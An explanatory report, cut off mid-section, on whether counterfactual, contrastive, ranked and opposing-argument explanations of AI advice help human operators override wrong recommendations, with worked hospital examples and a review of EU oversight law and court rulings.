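# Counterfactual explanations of AI advice and whether they preserve meaningful human override

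## What does it mean for an AI adviser to show its alternatives?

A counterfactual explanation of AI advice describes how a case would have had to differ for the AI system to advise something else. An example is "With a lower lactate reading, the system would not have recommended intensive care." Developers add these explanations to systems that recommend a decision but leave a person free to reject it. They hope that someone who can see what the advice depends on will notice more often when it is wrong.

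The adviser is the AI system, and the operator is the person who receives its advice and makes the decision, such as a clinician, a pilot, an analyst, or a volunteer in an experiment. An override is a decision by the operator that departs from the advice. Operators can override correct advice too, so an override is not good in itself. A productive override replaces wrong advice with a better decision, which requires the operator to both notice the error and find a better option.

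MYCIN, a 1970s expert system for bacterial infections, let its users ask "Why didn't you do X?" (Miller, 2018, *Contrastive Explanation*). The volume of work has since grown, and Byrne (2026), in *Imaginative Thought*, puts the number of algorithms that generate counterfactual explanations at more than several hundred.

Researchers use the terms for these explanations inconsistently. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, introduce counterfactual explanations as answers to the question "Why A rather than B?", which others would call a contrastive question. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, report that some researchers use both names for the same methods. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human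 Decision-Making Skills*, object to treating the two as the same. They use "counterfactual" for an explanation that explores how small changes to the inputs would lead to a different outcome, and "contrastive" for one that clarifies the difference between two outcomes. The same terms are often applied to two other displays, a ranked list of the options the adviser scored and an argument against the recommended option.

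### One patient and two advisers

An invented example shows how the four displays differ. A hospital's AI adviser uses two measurements: blood lactate, in millimoles per litre, which tends to rise when tissues run short of oxygen, and breathing rate, in breaths per minute. The adviser multiplies lactate by 0.5 and breathing rate by 0.1, adds the results, and recommends intensive care when the sum exceeds 3.5. This rule is too crude for a real hospital, but it is easy to check by hand. A patient arrives with a lactate of 4 and a breathing rate of 20. The sum is 2 + 2 = 4, so the adviser recommends intensive care, and a doctor has to decide whether to follow that advice.

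A second adviser instead scores three placements for the same patient on their suitability, from 0 to 1. Intensive care gets 0.62, a monitored ward 0.58 and a general ward 0.20.

| Display | What it varies | In the example | What the operator can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | The inputs | "With a lactate of 3, the advice would not have been intensive care." | Whether the advice hangs on a doubtful reading |
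| Contrastive explanation | Nothing: it compares two options for the same patient | "Intensive care rather than the monitored ward, because the patient may soon need a ventilator." | Whether the reason for preferring one option to the other holds |
| Ranked alternatives | The option | "Intensive care 0.62, monitored ward 0.58, general ward 0.20." | How close the runner-up came, and what to choose instead |
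| Opposing argument | The side of the case | "An asthma drug may have raised the lactate. The monitored ward could repeat the test in two hours." | Whether there is a good reason to reject the advice |

### The nearest case with different advice

The standard definition of a counterfactual explanation comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a paper about European data protection law. Such an explanation states that the system returned a certain score because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a different score if those variables had taken other values and everything else had stayed the same. Many statements can fit this form, and Wachter and colleagues prefer the one that changes the values as little as possible.

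To find it, they turn the training of a model around. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's internal weights until its outputs fit. Here the weights stay fixed, and an optimiser adjusts the data until the output changes. In symbols, it looks for the altered case x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real case, f is the trained model, y′ is the output that would count as different, and d measures how far the altered case lies from the real one. The first term penalises missing the target output. The second penalises straying from the patient at hand. The number λ sets the exchange rate between them, and the procedure solves for x′ again and again, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to the target.

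In the example, y′ is 3.5, the rule's cutoff. With λ at 2 or below, the best solution is to change nothing and miss that target. At λ = 10, the best altered case has a lactate of 3.2 and a score of 3.6. At λ = 100, these fall to 3.02 and 3.51. As λ grows, the solution approaches a lactate of 3, where the score is exactly 3.5 and no longer exceeds the cutoff. A lactate just under 3 is certain to flip the advice.

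Why does the search move the lactate and leave the breathing rate alone? That is the work of the distance:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The scaled change in each feature k is the size of the change divided by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the data points' distances from the feature's median. The MAD measures typical spread, and a few extreme patients cannot distort it. Dividing by it puts features with different units on one scale, so a change counts as large when it is large relative to that feature's typical spread.

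Suppose the typical spread is 1 for lactate and 4 for the breathing rate. Lowering the lactate from 4 to 3 is a distance of 1/1 = 1. Lowering the breathing rate from 20 to 15, which also brings the sum to 3.5, is a distance of 5/4 = 1.25. The lactate change is nearer, so the screen shows that one. (With a spread of 6 for the breathing rate, the second distance would fall to 0.83 and the doctor would read about breathing instead.) Making half of each change, for a lactate of 3.5 and a breathing rate of 17.5, is a distance of 1.125, which is also farther than the lactate change alone. Adding up absolute differences is known to produce answers that tend to change few features. Squared differences, scaled by the same spreads, would have given a lactate of about 3.4 and a breathing rate of about 18, which is just as correct but harder to take in at a glance.

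Wachter and colleagues found the same effect with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. Plain squared distance produced impossible values for race, such as fractions and negative numbers. When they used the MAD-scaled distance and restricted race to its two valid values, the results were easy to state in a sentence. For example, one student would have had an average predicted grade if their exam score had been 34.0.

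From such a statement, the doctor learns that a one-unit difference in lactate would change the advice. If the blood sample stood for an hour before analysis, which can push the reading up, she has a reason to repeat the test before following the advice. Wachter and colleagues name this kind of data check as one important use of counterfactuals, although they have in mind checks by the person the data describes. Their law school example suggests that counterfactuals can also give an operator grounds for distrusting the advice. For the Black students, the nearest counterfactual changed race as well as the exam score, which exposed the model's dependence on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race played no part.

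The doctor does not learn everything that contributed to the patient's score. Lactate and breathing rate each added 2.0, but the display mentions only lactate because it shows the smallest change rather than the largest contribution. Byrne describes a similar gap in how people explain events. In one of her experiments, a character chooses between two sealed envelopes, gets a hard multiplication instead of an easy one, and fails to solve it in 30 seconds. Participants who completed the sentence "it wouldn't have happened if…" tended to mention the other envelope. Those who completed "it happened because…" also mentioned the time limit, the lack of pen and paper, or bad luck.

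The display does not claim that every change in lactate would alter the advice. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) distinguishes five types of counterfactual and shows that nearly all existing methods produce the same type, which gives new values that would change the output in this one case. A stronger type identifies a part of the case where any change to that part alone would alter the decision. The patient's lactate does not qualify, because a reading of 5 or 3.2 would leave the recommendation unchanged. The 3.2 result is worth showing as an "even if" statement: even if the lactate had been 3.2, the advice would have been intensive care. Psychologists call this a semi-factual. It answers a question in the catalogue that Liao and Varshney describe, which was developed from interviews with 20 designers: what could change while the prediction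 stays the same? A semi-factual may be more useful than a counterfactual to a doctor who suspects a small measurement error.

Closeness can also mislead when the inputs are images. The same search, run on a picture, tends to find scattered pixel changes that are too faint to see but still flip the classification. Security researchers call these adversarial perturbations, and a radiologist could not use them. Wachter and colleagues wrote that the altered case must come from a possible world as well as lie near the real one, and they considered the method unreliable for images until researchers could better describe the space of possible worlds.

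### Several counterfactuals at once

A single counterfactual draws attention to one reading. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) presents DiCE, a method that produces a set of counterfactuals. It extends the formula above from one altered case to several, which the optimiser adjusts together.

The search starts from random cases and improves them step by step, for at most 5,000 steps. At each step it weighs whether each altered case gets the other output, how close the altered cases are to the real one on average, and how much they differ from each other. Once a case is safely past the cutoff, it incurs no further penalty for its output. Without that rule, the search would keep moving towards patients for whom the model's confidence is very high, which would make the changes needlessly large.

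The third count, diversity, is the new one. DiCE builds a table of similarities between the altered cases and computes its determinant, a single number that is zero when two cases are identical and grows as they move apart. In the hospital example, the set "lactate 3.0" and "lactate 2.9" scores about 0.09, while "lactate 3" and "breathing rate 15" scores about 0.78. The second set is slightly farther from the original case, but DiCE will select it if diversity has enough weight, giving the doctor two different readings to check. A separate step then trims the changes so that each case alters as few features as possible. Users can also limit the search by setting a range for a feature or specifying which features may change.

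The review *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes DiCE as well suited to healthcare because of this balance. *Designing for Complementarity* (2024) presents a healthcare prototype that shows the decision-maker two kinds of DiCE results. The ordinary search finds counterexamples, which are records very similar to the patient's that the model classifies differently. A constrained search finds similar records that the model classifies the same way. Together, they give a clinician some sense of which differences from this patient's record would change the model's classification.

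### Fact and foil

The explanations above all change details about the patient. A contrastive explanation keeps the patient the same and compares two answers. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls what happened the "fact" and the alternative that did not happen the "foil".

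Miller's example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well. A good answer cites something that separates fact from foil. *Contrastive Explanation* applies this to an image classifier that labels a bird a crow. The beak, feathers and wings all contributed to that label, but citing them doesn't help someone who asks why the label was not magpie. That person needs to know about the magpie's white colouring, which makes a much shorter explanation than the full list.

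Foils and counterfactuals are easy to confuse. Miller uses "counterfactual" for a hypothetical change in the cause and "foil" for a hypothetical outcome. Here, "lactate of 3" is a counterfactual and "monitored ward" is a foil. Buçinca and colleagues observe that the distinction matters much less when an adviser has only two possible outputs, because there is only one foil and every successful counterfactual leads to it. The hospital's first adviser has only two possible outputs, but its second has more.

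When there are three possible placements, the explanation a doctor needs depends on her foil, the placement she had in mind instead. Suppose the AI recommends intensive care, and the explanation on the screen is that the patient needs continuous monitoring. That is enough if she was planning to use the general ward, but not if she was planning to use the monitored ward, which also provides continuous monitoring. In that case, she needs to be told about the ventilator in intensive care. If she knows that the patient has refused ventilation, the reason for preferring intensive care no longer applies, and she can override the recommendation in good conscience.

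So someone has to choose the foil. Many methods use the model's closest class to the recommended one. Buçinca and colleagues argue that this may miss how people disagree with a model, and they built an alternative for an exercise-recommendation task. One model picks the recommendation, and a second predicts what an average person would have picked. A third component finds the dimensions on which the two choices differ, and a language model turns those into a sentence. This foil is a guess at the operator's own view. It may be wrong for a particular operator, but it is meant to capture the comparison relevant to an override, between the advice and what she would have done without it.

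### Near ties and the runner-up

A ranked list of alternatives shows the score for each option but not the reasons behind it. For the second adviser, the scores are 0.62, 0.58 and 0.20, so the doctor sees that the real choice is between intensive care and the monitored ward. If the intensive care unit has one bed left and another patient is on the way, a difference of 0.04 may not justify using the bed. The list also helps with the second half of a productive override, which is choosing what to do instead after deciding that the advice is wrong.

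A counterfactual may not reveal that two options are nearly tied. How far the inputs must move before the advice changes depends on the gap between the top two scores and on how fast that gap shrinks as the inputs move. Suppose the gap is 0.04 and the patient's lactate is 4. If each unit of lactate shifts the gap by 0.04, a drop from 4 to 3 levels the scores, and a counterfactual explanation would make the advice look delicate. If each unit shifts it by only 0.01, the lactate would have to fall to zero, which no living patient has, and the doctor could easily conclude that the recommendation is secure, even though the scores are the same in both cases. Conversely, one option can lead by a wide margin even though a tiny change in one input would reverse the order.

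The counterfactual shows how sensitive the advice is to the facts, and it can't replace the ranking, which shows how much the operator would give up, by the adviser's own estimate, by choosing differently. How informative the ranking is depends on its units. A gap of 0.04 on a vague suitability scale is a near tie, while the same gap in the probability of survival is four patients in every hundred. Nor can the doctor tell from a list of bare numbers whether the adviser scored the monitored ward sensibly.

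### The case against the advice

The displays so far all start from the adviser's output. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, sees this as a bias. He writes that a counterfactual explanation lets a person ask why another option is not the best, but gives no reasons why that option might be right. He finds contrastive explanation similarly one-sided because it presents evidence for the recommended option and against the others, which makes it closer to persuasion.

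A contrastive explanation can expose a bad reason, as in the ventilator example, and a counterfactual can point to a suspect reading, but in both cases the operator has to come up with the objection herself. An opposing argument gives her the best case for rejecting the recommended option or for taking a named alternative. For example, the argument might be that an asthma drug may account for the lactate, the patient is alert, and a monitored ward can repeat the test in two hours.

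The drug in the opposing argument was never an input to the first adviser, so no counterfactual about that adviser could have mentioned it. This is the argument's strength, but it also makes the argument different in kind from a counterfactual explanation. Miller's 2017 survey distinguishes an explanation, which concerns how a system reached a decision, from a justification, which concerns why a decision is good and need not describe the process. An opposing argument is a justification for the other side, so even an excellent one may teach the doctor nothing about the first adviser. She should judge it as she would a colleague's objection, by whether it is true and relevant to this patient.

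### Why a counterfactual is not a forecast

The statement "With a lactate of 3, the advice would not have been intensive care" describes what a formula returns when someone types in a different number. It does not imply that lowering the patient's lactate to 3 would put them out of danger.

Wachter and colleagues say explicitly that their counterfactuals describe a system's beliefs, "which need not reflect reality". In a footnote, they imagine someone who trusts a person more for being a Capricorn. This believer would have trusted the person less had they been born in another month, but that doesn't mean birthdays affect honesty. The same can be true of a trained model, which has learned which features occur together in its data. Tešić and Hahn point out that a feature may even be an effect of the thing the model predicts. For example, expensive clothes can help predict a high salary without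 raising anyone's pay.

A change that alters the advice may not help the patient. A drug could clear lactate from the blood without treating the infection that put it there. The patient's lactate would fall to 3 and the advice would change, but the patient would be as ill as before. Holding "everything else constant" raises another problem. In the formula, lactate can fall while the breathing rate stays at 20, but a treatment that works may well lower both, so the altered patient on the screen may be one that no treatment would produce. Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in DiCE, which can propose that someone gain a higher degree while growing younger, and they suggest filtering out such cases with causal rules. The advice is also distinct from the outcome, because a rule about whom to admit contains no estimate of who would recover.

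Predicting what would happen to the patient requires a causal model, which describes how changing one quantity affects the others. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of counterfactuals uses such a model. DiCE instead queries the model trained on the data, and *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) sets out to show that methods of this kind do so. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models because accurate ones are hard to build and harder to explain to lay people. But they allowed that experts might want them, and their example of a medical professional choosing an intervention to move a patient out of an at-risk group is close to the operator's position.

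People do mistake one reading for the other. Tešić and Hahn asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group heard nothing about AI. A second learned that an AI system had used certain factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third also read a counterfactual explanation for each of nine factors, some of them silly. For example, they read that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. The third group was more willing than either of the others to recommend that Tom act on the factors. But it did not rate the factors as better predictors of salary than the second group did, so the explanations seem to have changed beliefs about causes in particular. In a second experiment, a warning that AI systems capture correlations and not necessarily causes weakened the effect.

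The researchers made up the explanations, and every one implied that the factor raised salaries. They also inferred causal belief from participants' willingness to recommend an action. A doctor knows far more about lactate than most people know about office plants and pay, so she may be better at resisting a false causal story, but she may also find one about lactate much easier to believe than one about office plants.

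### Advice for an applicant, evidence for an operator

Much of the literature on counterfactual explanations concerns explanations given to the person affected by a decision, rather than to the person making it. Wachter and colleagues list three aims: helping the affected person understand the decision, contest it, and learn what to change to get a better result next time. Researchers call the third aim recourse. Wachter and colleagues' standard example is a refused borrower who would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, warn against carrying conclusions from one setting to the other, because the reader of a recourse explanation is "a decision subject and not a decision-making worker".

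The borrower takes the lender's rule as given and wants a way past it, while the operator wants to know whether the rule has gone wrong in this case. If a small change would flip the decision, that is good news for the borrower, who is close to approval, but it warns the operator that a modest error in the data could have produced the advice. The borrower also cares only about moving from refusal to approval, and Mothilal and colleagues accordingly define a counterfactual as a nearby case that gets the "desired class". A doctor has no desired class, and would want to know what could flip the advice just as much when the adviser was about to send a patient home.

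Both readers may know things the algorithm does not. In Upadhyay and colleagues' example, a lender's explanation recommends earning $10,000 more to an applicant who cannot act on it because her childcare duties rule out extra shifts. A doctor's private knowledge plays a different role, because she has to weigh it against the advice. She may know, for example, that the blood sample stood too long or that the patient has refused a ventilator.

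The two purposes call for different features. A good recourse method leaves out whatever the applicant cannot change, such as age, and DiCE lets its users exclude features for this reason. If the hospital's adviser also used age, its advice for this patient might flip if she were five years younger. A recourse tool would leave out that counterfactual because the patient cannot change her age. The doctor would want to see it in order to judge whether five years should make the difference between intensive care and a ward.

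## When is the power to override meaningful, and what does the law require?

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, each with its own level of support. Staff could change a person's category if they thought the algorithm was wrong. But they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and the on-screen presentation made the results hard to judge. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. The case comes from *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how the EU's own institutions handle personal data.

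The Polish staff had the formal power to override, because the rules allowed them to say no. Effective power is the ability to say no when the advice is wrong. This requires permission, but the operator also needs knowledge that bears on whether the advice is right, the skill to judge it, time to think, and superiors who tolerate disagreement. She also needs an alternative she can choose. If the monitored ward is full, the doctor in the hospital example can't send the patient there, even if she disbelieves the recommendation of intensive care.

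Showing alternatives helps with only some of these conditions. A counterfactual explanation adds knowledge, and a ranked list shows other options. Neither frees a bed or changes a manager's mind, and both take time to read. In a job centre where managers forbid overrides, a better screen would probably have changed very little.

An operator who is able to intervene may still not want to. The EDPS adopts four conditions from Sterz and colleagues (2024): a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, agency, and "fitting intentions", which means a real commitment to reducing the risks. Its example of operators lacking such intentions is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax records against welfare recipients' declared income and sent out debt notices. Staff could in theory review and reject the notices, but managers set volume targets, and many staff processed the notices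 without checking them properly.

### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have a more demanding standard, meaningful human control, which grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) sets out the best-known version, which Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published in 2018. They count the people, rules and institutions around the software as part of the system, and they set two conditions that the system must meet.

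The tracking condition is that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Reasons here include goals, plans, norms and values. The system has to identify the relevant ones, weigh them and act on the balance. Suppose the patient has refused ventilation, and the adviser has no input for that. The hospital's system tracks the refusal if the doctor knows about it and can change the placement. With the same software, the system fails to track it if she approves forty recommendations a shift without opening the records.

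The tracing condition requires at least one person to understand what the system can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. That person needs suitable training and a technical means of acting on the responsibility, so an organisation cannot meet the condition just by picking someone to blame. For instance, after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018, declaring the safety driver responsible would not have been enough.

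Kozlovski illustrates how tracing can fail with a case adapted from Baum and colleagues (2022). Herbert, a personnel manager, rejects a job applicant, April, because an accredited adviser recommended it. The adviser is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to believe it isn't. He could have overridden it at any moment. On this account, he still bears none of three separate kinds of responsibility for the discrimination. He lacks accountability because he doesn't know he is discriminating, which makes him hard to blame. He lacks answerability because he cannot explain why April was rejected, and attributability because the decision does not express his own values.

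A counterfactual explanation such as "With a different ethnicity, the system would have recommended an interview" might have helped him by giving him the knowledge he lacked. Kozlovski regards access to a system's reasons as a common and often effective way to achieve tracing, but reports Santoni de Sio's warning that explainability is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

### When the reasons do not pick a winner

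Both conditions seem to assume that the relevant reasons, properly weighed, favour one option. Kozlovski argues that often they do not.

The philosopher Joseph Raz thought that two options can be neither equal nor one better than the other. He thought a common view of rational choice left this out. On that view, a person should choose whichever option is better all things considered, and may as well toss a coin if the two are exactly equal. But someone choosing between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist may find that neither is better, yet it would be strange to call them equal. A standard test is to improve one option slightly. If the two careers were exactly equal, an extra £500 a year for the lawyer would make law the better choice, and for most people it wouldn't. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination. It differs from ignorance because the person may already know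 everything relevant about both careers.

The same can happen with the second hospital adviser, which scored intensive care at 0.62 and the monitored ward at 0.58. Suppose intensive care offers a frail patient a somewhat better chance of survival but means sedation and little time with her family. The scores combine survival and comfort on one scale, so someone must have decided how much weight to give each. The 0.04 gap is therefore partly a value judgement, although it looks like a measurement.

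Kozlovski finds that existing proposals for tracking do not solve this. One proposal is to have systems respond only to good reasons and disregard bad ones that merely motivate someone, but this doesn't help when all the reasons are good, as they are for law and for the clarinet. Another is to draw moral boundaries in advance, but this leaves some choices within the boundaries unsettled. Giving each reason a number would settle every case, but it requires a unit of measurement that may not exist. Kozlovski's example is an officer deciding how to deal with soldiers who have mutinied over unpaid wages. Commanders have both negotiated and ordered executions in such cases, and Kozlovski thinks no calculation would reveal the best response.

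Tracing runs into trouble because a reason for one option does not explain why it beat the other. Kozlovski imagines a meal planner that recommends a banana over a pear "because of its creaminess". Asked whether creaminess matters more than the pear's sweetness, the planner can only repeat that the banana is creamy. That is a harmless absurdity at dinner. But suppose an adviser recommends giving an organ to patient A rather than patient B, and cites A's age. The doctor cannot answer to B's family with that alone, because other facts favoured B. She needs to know what they were and how the system traded them off. (Kozlovski concedes that a bare reason may be enough for accountability, where the main concern is to rule out clearly bad reasons.)

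So if an adviser shows only "patient A", the doctor may not realize that there was still a choice to make. A contrastive explanation comes closest to what she needs because it explains why A was chosen over B. But Miller's complaint about such explanations applies here, because they usually give the reasons for A and against B, and she also needs the reasons for B. A ranked list with decimal scores could make matters worse by suggesting that a formula had settled the question.

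One proposal is that advisers should make no recommendation in such cases. Kozlovski worries that this would make them much less useful if the cases are common. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that when neither option is better, a person can commit herself to one and thereby give herself a reason to choose it. An adviser could instead show both eligible options, with the considerations on each side, and let the person commit to one. This also fits the framework's definition of a system, which includes the doctor, so the whole system can respond to human reasons without the software resolving the choice.

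This is a reason to show alternatives even when the advice is not wrong. It also shows a limit of productive override as a concept, since that requires wrong advice and a better decision. A doctor who chooses the monitored ward in an underdetermined case has neither corrected the advice nor made a mistake. Experiments that score every decision against one right answer cannot detect such a benefit. It is hard to say how large the benefit might be, because Kozlovski relies largely on invented cases and calls for real ones.

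### A definition of effective oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and 18 colleagues, including Miller, 2026) takes a more practical approach, drawing on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. The oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

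By this definition, neither a signature on every case nor a high number of overrides is evidence of effective oversight. Gaube and colleagues describe three levels of ambition for oversight. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. The next is error detection, where a person spots a bad output and decides whether to override it. The most demanding is synergy, where people reject bad outputs and accept good ones, ideally so that person and system together outperform either alone. If synergy is the goal, a doctor who rejects correct advice adds a risk. A display that made her reject more advice, good and bad alike, could therefore make oversight less effective.

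To intervene, people need enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to change it. Gaube and colleagues warn that without that control, an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm but gives them no agency to do so.

They also separate the people who use a system from those who oversee it, although one person may do both. A radiologist can correct the report on one patient, but a colleague may have to review months of reports to notice that the system works less well for one group of patients than for another. Showing the radiologist more alternatives for each patient is a poor substitute for that review.

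### What the AI Act gives the operator

The main duties in the EU's 2024 AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Article 14 requires their providers to make effective human oversight possible. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay alert to the risk of over-relying on it, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation. Under Article 13, the system must be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and its instructions must describe any features that help explain that output. Article 26 requires that organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

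None of these articles requires an adviser to show ranked alternatives, a counterfactual or an opposing argument. Article 14 leaves the choice of means open and mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what might help. A provider could probably comply with clear instructions, a confidence score and a working reject button, although a lawyer could reasonably argue that, for some advisers, nobody can sensibly decide to override a recommendation without knowing the other options.

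These duties do not apply yet. The law firm page *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (Cuatrecasas, 2026) reports that an amending regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026. The obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for systems embedded in regulated products on 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The delay gives the EU's standardisation committee time to write the technical standards for compliance, which could still address alternatives. In December 2026, the duty closest to the operator is a general one on AI literacy, which requires providers and organisations using AI to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it.

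Article 86 of the Act lets someone significantly harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This applies even if an operator had the final say. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it depends on the high-risk category, whose rules the EU has postponed, so it is unclear how far anyone can rely on it yet.

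### The counterfactual that the Court of Justice described

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. Where the contract or consent exception applies, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

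A decision with a purely token review still counts as automated, so whether an operator's review is meaningful has legal consequences. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks. It held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to lend. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review from the innovation lab of the French data protection authority, CNIL, interprets the ruling to mean that the bank employees' involvement was not meaningful because they systematically followed the score.

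How often operators follow advice does not by itself show whether they have a meaningful power to override it. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. That rate is a reason to look closer, but officers who judged each case for themselves would also often agree with advice that was usually right.

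Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court explained this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but a national court might accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

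This is in effect a counterfactual explanation, and it is the clearest support for one in these rules. The Court offered it as one acceptable method but did not require it. The Dutch data protection authority took a similar view in draft guidelines of April 2026. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) reports that the explanation techniques discussed in the draft include telling people which changes in their data would have led to a different result. According to the draft, organisations may need to add further information.

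The right to this kind of explanation belongs to the customer, and the ruling does not entitle the operator to see the counterfactual before deciding. The right also applies mainly to decisions in which no operator played a meaningful part. If a bank employee really weighs the score and makes up her own mind, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the customer's claim to the explanation becomes weaker. However, the wording of Article 15, "at least in those cases", leaves room for a broader reading.

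| Provision | Who benefits | What they are due | Must it include alternatives? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the system | Information for interpreting the output | No | Postponed |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | The means to understand, interpret and override it | No | Postponed |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No | Unclear |
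| GDPR, Article 15 | The person affected | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision | No, but a counterfactual may be enough | Applies |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The person affected | Protection from solely automated decisions | No | Applies |

### What data protection authorities say reviewers need

The authorities' guidance is more specific than the legislation about the operator. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), advised that public bodies can use algorithms to select cases for closer examination without specific legislation if they have first dealt with the risk of discrimination and a person then makes a meaningful assessment.

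Its consultation draft of March 2025, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), describes what such an assessment requires. Reviewers need to be competent to make the decision and to understand, at least generally, how the algorithm reaches its results. They should be able to consider facts that the algorithm leaves out. For example, an algorithm may flag a warehouse worker for clocking in late, while a reviewer can see that the worker had a dental appointment. Reviewers also need enough time, and the power to overrule the result without fear of harsh punishment for mistakes. The authority issued its final guidelines (Digital Government, 2025) in July 2025.

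The draft comes close to discussing alternatives when it describes how software can narrow a reviewer's choices. An official who once worked out a tailored solution may now have only "yes" and "no" on her screen. She can still reject the advice, but she cannot enter the better decision that would make her override productive. The draft also notes that people find it hard to defend a judgement against a number. An interviewer may conclude that a candidate lacks leadership qualities, then learn that an algorithm gave the candidate's cover letter a 9, and begin to doubt an impression that is much harder to put into words.

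Barot also argues that to challenge a bare score and propose another, a reviewer would usually have to repeat the inference that produced it. By that reasoning, a ranked list of scores gives the operator several numbers she cannot check instead of one. The "genuine alternative to the AI system's output" that Barot says oversight must provide is a person who can detect errors and depart from the output, not a list of options on the screen.

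Barot recommends changing the order of events, because a suggestion from the system tends to anchor the reviewer if it comes first. She can form an independent view if the system adds information after she has considered a decision, or if she and the system each reach a decision and a third party resolves any disagreement. In either arrangement, though, a reviewer who has already made up her mind may simply reject whatever the system adds. The Dutch draft uses a similar sequence as a test. An organisation can ask reviewers to decide several cases before the algorithm gives any input, and then compare the answers.

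The EDPS names counterfactual explanations as one practical way to clarify individual decisions, along with SHAP and LIME, two methods that estimate how much each input contributed. But it lists "transparency and explainable AI improve human oversight" among the assumptions that can mislead. It warns that explanations tend to describe routine operation and may not reveal that a case lies outside the system's competence, which is when an operator most needs to know. It puts at least as much weight on training that includes examples of the system's failures, time for review, and an employer who does not punish overrides. The EDPS says its report offers no legal interpretation, and Barot's is a review of research, so neither creates a duty to follow these suggestions.

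### Military advisers that rank plans

The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. In the United States, the best-known policy on human control of military AI is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

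The argument that the directive leaves out advisers is that its subject is weapon systems. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A planning adviser does neither; it ranks courses of action, the military term for candidate plans, and might recommend striking a bridge tonight over surrounding the town. Officers then write the orders, and troops carry them out with other equipment. On this reading, a headquarters could build its planning around such an adviser without triggering the directive's requirements for weapon design, testing and review.

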